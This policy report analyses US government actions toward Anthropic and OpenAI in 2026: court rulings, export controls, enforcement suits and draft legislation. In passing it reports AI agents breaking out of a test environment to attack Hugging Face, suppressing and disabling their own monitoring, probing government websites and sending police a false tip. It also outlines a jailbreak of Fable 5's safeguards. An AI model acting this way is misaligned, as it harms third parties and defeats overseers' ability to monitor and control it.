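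In August, San Francisco judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the defence law as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its own model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would redesign Claude to withhold functions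 the military considered necessary and authorised.

The evidence behind that fear was limited. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and some earlier refusals by Claude to do government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved.

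The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. A saboteur hides what it is doing, while Anthropic had told the Pentagon in advance what Claude would refuse. The majority answered that the military loses the function whether or not the contractor discloses its restrictions.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because each court applied a different law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and that FASCSA does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. But it rejected Anthropic's constitutional free-speech and due-process claims. Lin's finding that officials wanted to punish Anthropic therefore stands, as does the D.C. Circuit's ruling that they had enough evidence to exclude it anyway.

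The ruling could also affect other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* argues that it may let the government use a tool associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. OpenAI's bans on certain military uses could create such a conflict if a future Pentagon objected to them.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek's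 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

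The direct cost to Anthropic looks small. Government contracts supply under 1% of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic claims billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure. Some of the loss could come from contractors who find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

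### Mythos Preview makes officials want access

A month after the designation, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them.

Anthropic therefore restricted the release through Project Glasswing, which let partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the plan depended on giving defenders a head start.

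In response to the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the cyberattack risk from such models. The Treasury also asked for access to Mythos Preview to search its own systems for flaws. Bessent and Powell were responding to what the model could do, and there is no sign that Anthropic's rank among developers mattered to them.

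The White House reportedly objected when Anthropic planned to give the model to more organisations. According to press reports, officials worried about the security of a wider release, and some doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. The second concern implies that the model is a scarce national resource, which is strange given that its supplier is supposedly unreliable.

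Michael did not accept that there was a contradiction. In May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling because the model could find and patch flaws. The two positions are compatible in principle, since an agency can use a model to find bugs in its own software while refusing to build weapons around it. They are harder to reconcile with the order Trump announced in February for every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

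On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to advanced models, which the National Security Agency would test. The order covered all frontier developers, and ten days later the administration used a compulsory tool against one of them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two models built on the same technology in June. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was meant for specialists, while Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, especially in cybersecurity. A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past these safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Claude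 through its cloud, so it had little to gain from a ban.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The "deemed export" rule in US export law makes this possible, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

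CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers anyway, saying that nothing less would ensure compliance. This was plausible, since a developer that sells to the public usually does not know its users' nationality. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose by making every customer feel the order's effect.

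Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

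In its statement, Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous capabilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, almost no new frontier model could go on sale.

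The government never published its evidence, but there is a reasonable case for its concern. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could only expose what GPT-5.5 could do, whereas a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose something close to Mythos 5. On that view, even a minor bypass was a warning that the safeguards could fail, whatever it revealed. Anthropic said in its statement that the disclosed jailbreaks gave users nothing specific to Mythos. That answers a claim that they had already caused harm, but not the concern that later jailbreaks might expose more.

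Anthropic may also have made things worse. Semafor reported that the company had dismissed White House concerns that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic staff went to Washington that weekend to negotiate.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, his department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, eighteen days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026).

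Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* cited a source saying that Anthropic had added a safeguard against bypass techniques and that the flaws regulators had identified were fixed before the controls ended. This suggests that the flaws were real, though Anthropic would have had reason to add a safeguard either way to get its main product back on sale.

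The legal basis was uncertain. Reddie explains that export controls assume a product crosses a border, whereas Fable 5 stayed on servers and only its answers crossed borders. The government normally publishes which technology needs a licence and lets companies apply for one, but the administration did not do this. Lutnick said he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, a description of a licensing system Congress had not created.

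Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It said this power should come from a law with a transparent and fair process, and that the June order did not meet that standard.

### Trump's allies disagree

The order split people who had supported Trump's AI policy. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended that policy rather than Anthropic. He recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the global AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

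Some evidence supports the objection. Two security evaluations found that Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, and American customers looking for lower costs were using more Chinese open-weight models. If the evaluations are right, taking Fable 5 off the market would hurt its American users more than it hindered attackers, who could switch to a similar model. But the claim of parity is weak, because hardly anyone who wanted to make the comparison had access to Mythos-class models.

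By then the dispute also involved OpenAI. The White House asked it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI gave the model to vetted partners first. Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking the customers. Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, supported clear rules but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

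Others on the right backed tough treatment, at least of Anthropic. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit to leave the Pentagon's designation in place, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats from frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians had sided with Anthropic in the same case.

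Officials also disagreed in tone. Lutnick presented the end of the export controls as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI, while Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November, the day after it listed on the stock market. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, criticised the timing of Michael's remark because Anthropic's shares were falling. The administration therefore had at least two policies towards Anthropic, one at Commerce and one at the Pentagon.

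### Was GPT-6 Astra treated differently?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after announcing that it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That put Astra in roughly the same class as Mythos 5. OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group and released a more restricted version. It warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

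The administration issued no public order against OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI also had warmer relations with the White House than Anthropic did. Altman stood beside Trump there in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project, while Trump mocked Amodei in September 2026 as a "perfect little angel". This contrast may suggest that the administration stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and let Astra through because of who made them, but it does not prove it.

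The comparison is flawed because the launches were three months apart and procedures changed in between. By September, Anthropic had agreed with Commerce on how to handle new releases, and OpenAI had already accepted a staged release of GPT-5.6. Astra is better compared with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same week. The government issued no public order against Fable 5.1 either, even though Anthropic was loosening its safeguards and said some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

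The nearest comparison to the binding order Anthropic received in June is the request OpenAI received that month about GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was already on sale, though, while GPT-5.6 was not. Officials can ask a company to postpone a launch, but a recall usually requires more than a request. The government may also have negotiated privately with OpenAI over Astra, in which case the absence of a public order would be weak evidence that it applied little pressure.

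### The warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in its October share-sale filing that its public positions could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The filing listed the Pentagon case, the possible return of export controls and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, which also covers Anthropic's competitors.

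Such a warning does not prove that the government has treated Anthropic selectively. US securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to its business, and shareholders may sue if it omits one that later comes true. Lawyers therefore include any plausible risk. Deccan Chronicle notes that SpaceX's filing included a similar warning about its dependence on good relations with US agencies. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks, including the risk that AI could threaten human existence.

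Some of the dangers listed in the filing are also not specific to Anthropic. The administration's $100,000 payment for certain new skilled-worker visas applies to employers generally. The filing also mentions visa action against Anthropic's staff, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that this does not establish that officials have taken any. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers feared than of what the government did. Lin's ruling is stronger evidence of the government's conduct, because she found retaliation after hearing from both sides.

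### Seek access, restrict, punish or protect?

The government's actions towards frontier developers in 2026 fall into four kinds, though the administration would dispute some of the labels.

| Action | Kind | Developer affected | Reason officials gave or reportedly gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February order to stop using Claude | Punish | Anthropic | It refused to allow all lawful uses |
| March supply-chain designations | Punish, or protect the military's supply chain | Anthropic | Its restrictions could disrupt operations |
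| Treasury's request for Mythos Preview | Seek access | Anthropic | To find flaws in government systems |
| Objection to a wider Mythos release | Restrict access | Anthropic | Security and scarce computing capacity |
| June executive order on early testing | Seek access | All, voluntarily | To find threats before release |
| June export controls | Restrict access | Anthropic | A possible jailbreak of Fable 5 |
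| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | Restrict access | OpenAI | Security concerns |
| Lifting of the export controls | Protect | Anthropic | To strengthen American leadership in AI |

There is least evidence of a government protecting its leading developer. Lifting a restriction the government had itself imposed protects a developer only slightly, and nothing here helped Anthropic against its American competitors. American limits on selling advanced chips to China protect all American developers, not only the leader.

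Being ahead explains some of these actions better than others. Nobody asked for access to a model just because it was first on a benchmark, and the Treasury took an interest only after a capability appeared that no competitor had yet demonstrated in public. Officials also based restrictions on capability, and they asked OpenAI to wait as well once it had a model they considered powerful enough. Danger and leadership are hard to separate because the first developer to build a dangerous capability is both the leader and the source of the risk.

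The February order and the March designations need a different explanation, because OpenAI was then ahead on most visible measures. Anthropic stood out because the military depended on its model and the company would not give up control over certain uses. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Large buyers normally want more than one supplier, and the change would have made sense even without a quarrel. But the Pentagon could have used several suppliers without stopping its contractors from using Claude.

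Personal hostility also played a part, by Trump's own account. He said in June that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat the week before, though relations had since improved, according to Axios (2026). That was the week of the export controls. An opinion that changed so quickly was probably not based only on a technical assessment of the company's model. Another Semafor article argued that Anthropic shared much of the administration's economic agenda and had provoked it needlessly, for instance with Amodei's predictions of mass job losses.

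Anthropic also had few industry allies to speak for it. By July it was the only frontier developer that had declined to sign an open letter to Washington led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A leader that keeps its distance from both the government and its competitors is easier to punish, because those competitors can benefit from its trouble. The Pentagon's need for other suppliers, for example, helped OpenAI, whatever its executives thought of the designation.

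## Does a visible lead bring regulation?

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by name, but legislators usually write rules for every company that fits a description, and regulators investigate the companies they suspect of breaking them. A developer that pulls ahead could therefore prompt new rules for the whole field or become the first company regulators investigate. Both happened in Europe after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

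### The response to ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. The limit was the leader's own model, so a pause would have constrained OpenAI most, while its competitors could have kept working until they matched GPT-4. Musk stood to gain from that because he had incorporated a competitor, xAI, earlier that month. No government ordered a pause.

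On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority said that a leak had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and that it did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to opt out of training and an age check. In February the authority had issued a similar order against Replika, a much less popular companion chatbot, so it did not act only against the leader.

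On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale, with the power to withdraw licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and wanted the rules to spare smaller companies. The licensing requirement would have applied to any company above the limit, though OpenAI was then the most obvious one.

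The European Union had been working on its AI Act since April 2021. The European Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for systems that sort job applicants, for example. A model with many uses did not fit this scheme. Before ChatGPT came out, national governments had drafted a placeholder for general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on the developers of such models. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves. France and Germany each had a young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American companies.

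Under the compromise of December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). EU officials said at the time that GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, exceeded this threshold. Legislators had set it at about the level of OpenAI's best model, though the Act does not name the company.

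### How laws pick out the largest developers

American legislators also count operations, but most add a revenue test. Their usual threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It comes from Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and other states kept the threshold.

| Law | Threshold for the strictest duties | Main duties | Start |
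|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500m | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
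| New York's RAISE Act | A model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500m | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual revenue above $500m | Annual audits | Audits from 2028 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all pass the revenue test, since California counts the income of a developer's affiliates. The computing test is harder for outsiders to check because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. Independent estimates put xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, above 10^26 operations, and the other four developers' current best models very probably exceed that too. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold by mid-2025.

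A limit set near the frontier applies to the leader first and to followers as they catch up, so for a while it works almost like a rule for one company. The EU's limit lost that effect within two years. The $500m test never had it, because Google and Meta meet it regardless of how well their models perform. None of these laws adds duties when a developer takes the lead or removes them when it falls behind.

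DeepSeek's R1, which caused so much alarm in January 2025, would also have fallen below the computing limits. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model R1 was built on, which is under a third of the EU's limit and about 3% of California's.

Such laws have met opposition even though they exempt smaller companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500m. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

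### The enforcement wave of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity. The test environment was meant to have no internet access. The attack lasted several days. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions, according to a letter from fifteen state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The attorneys general write that OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

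| Date in 2026 | Action | Target | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida sues | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Concealing serious risks of ChatGPT |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general demand that OpenAI keep its records and stop its hacking tests | OpenAI | The breach |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | OpenAI | The breach |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | OpenAI | The breach |
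| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry | The industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible harm to consumers |
| 14 October | Eight states sue separately | OpenAI | Harm to children, deception and rogue agents |
| Mid-October | The FTC demands documents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents, privacy and marketing |
| 16 November | California sues | OpenAI | The breach and misleading safety claims |
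| 17 November | Oregon sues for $2bn | OpenAI | Child safety |

The FTC enforces consumer protection law and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands and told executives at Anthropic and several other developers to testify, according to Asianet Newsable. The FTC also planned to question METR. The European Commission, which on 2 August gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, also sent requests for information.

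Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The FTC's inquiry became public the next day (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member, but according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the task force seemed more concerned with keeping the American industry ahead than with regulating it.

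### Was it the lead or the breach?

Several of these efforts began before the breach. Florida claimed that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, which had nothing to do with Hugging Face (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a draft AI law ready by 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) described an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI" in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

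The fifteen attorneys general, on the other hand, cited the breach as their reason for writing. They told OpenAI to stop any test that prompts its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run one safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's lack of safeguards in the attack. Party loyalty does not explain the letter, since all fifteen signatories were Republicans and Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax.

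The FTC's motives are less clear. An official told Reuters that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies before the attack, and that the attack made the matter more urgent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An agency has some reason to claim that it saw a problem coming, and the FTC's public record before the breach suggests otherwise. On 1 July, three weeks before the breach became public, the commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

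The main charge in the eight October lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, given dangerous medical advice and collected children's data without proper consent. Much of this resembles the claims over Facebook and Instagram that Meta settled in August for $18bn. With that recent success to copy, the states would probably have sued OpenAI even if its agents had never left the test.

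The breach still changed what the states asked for. Six of the eight had signed the August letter. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arkansas asked the court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until better safeguards exist, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. thezvi attributed Arkansas's request to all eight states.

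Which company the states sued is a better test of whether leadership mattered. Anthropic's revenue had exceeded OpenAI's since the second quarter, and its agents had also misbehaved. Engadget reported that in October they had tried to get into government websites, and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was looking closely at both companies. But all the state suits in the table are against OpenAI, so leading in revenue did not make Anthropic the main target.

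OpenAI led in users, and the states suing it put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half in their complaints, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The lead mattered in these cases because having more users exposed more people, including children, to the alleged harm. More users also usually mean larger penalties, because many consumer protection laws set a fine for each violation.

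After California sued OpenAI, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major developer had identified (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The problem is not OpenAI's alone, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's case concerns a specific attack on another company. It also relies on OpenAI's own report that some agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a court to take away any profit it made from the practices he describes. The next day, Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* that Oregon had filed a claim, which again concerned children and addiction.

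### Do leaders ask for rules to protect themselves?

Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to serve themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Critics made the same charge after Altman asked for licences, since licensing burdens an established company less than a new one. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting to capture regulation of the industry. Meta trailed their companies on closed models and was giving its own models away, so it had a stake in the argument too. Two years later David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic, which then earned far less than OpenAI, so critics do not accuse only the leader.

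OpenAI's record fits a simpler account, in which a company supports rules until they become expensive. Time magazine reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI still had by far the most users then, so if licensing would have protected it from competitors, Altman was rejecting that protection.

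As in the dispute over pacing, the companies answer that such rules apply only to them. Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the 10^26 limit and sets duties that increase with a developer's size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a good answer for the many start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but a weaker one for a company that wants to become a frontier developer. If complying cost $10m a year, an invented figure, that would be 2% of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500m, and about 0.03% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

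### Anthropic's draft bill

The dispute came to a head on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. This time, the loudest critics thought the leader was asking for too little regulation.

Under the draft, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators. The developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* sets out when the government could then block a model:

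- The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage.
- The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model escaping its developer's control.
- A federal judge in Washington would have to agree, and no other agency could stop a model independently.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* pointed out that Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had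 done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Others were harsher. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has long justified competing at the frontier partly by saying that a leading company has influence in Washington that it can use to argue for stronger safety rules. Hashim concluded that the company had used that influence for its business interests instead. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a description of safety advocates as "viscerally angry", and in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) reported that the company was on the defensive.

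Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi quoted and disputed. Cimino said that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without some limit on state laws, and that the limits should be narrow. He promised to revise the draft to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and require developers to be able to shut down a model.

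Cimino compared the process for blocking models with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse the power. thezvi objected that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model at once and let the developer challenge the decision in court afterwards.

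Anthropic's experience this year supports arguments on both sides. If the company described the evidence correctly, the Commerce Department could hardly have met the draft's standard in June, so the draft would have protected Anthropic from the order against Fable 5. But Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated, so the fear of abuse is more than a pretext. A court hearing within days, before or after a short suspension, would address both concerns better than either the June order or the draft.

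Whether the draft would weaken the government's power, as Hashim claims, depends on how courts would read it. Business Today says the draft bans any other agency from halting a model, while Cimino said that it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, officials could still do what they did in June. If the ban covers those powers, officials would lose the only means they have used to force a frontier model off the market.

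The critics also attacked the harm threshold of 50 people or $1bn, which Anthropic took from California's law. thezvi argued that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered it, and that any sensible law should have required OpenAI to report the attack. The criticism seems too strong on reporting, because Cimino said the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. It has more force on stopping a model. Although the test is the risk of harm rather than harm already done, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent when OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. thezvi welcomed one change, which would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

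Capture in Stigler's sense would produce rules that burden newcomers more than the leader. The draft's critics instead accuse Anthropic of preferring weak rules for everyone, including itself. There is better evidence for that, since the draft was weaker than a bill already before the House. But Anthropic was asking for legal duties that the White House accord did not contain.

### Congress in December 2026

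Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main obstacle was preemption of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

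The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The technology industry wants a single standard, and its trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group assumes faster use of AI would bring.

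Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

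The November elections strengthened the side that wants more regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

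Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than they have. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also disagree on how to organise the work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee because it would take over part of their responsibilities.

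State governments may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five, including Iowa and Kansas. As a result, new officials will inherit two of the October lawsuits against OpenAI. In Utah, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in June and plans to bring his bill back next session.

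## How do governments respond when the leader is foreign?

Governments have little direct power over a developer based in another country. The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but the Canadian and German governments could only ask for access to it. Governments can also block a foreign product, pay for a domestic alternative or bargain with the developer's own government. Officials tried all of these in 2025 and 2026. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, America's allies wanted access but could not get it. After DeepSeek released R1, which was available to anyone, several of the same governments tried to stop their staff from using it.

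### Shut out of Mythos

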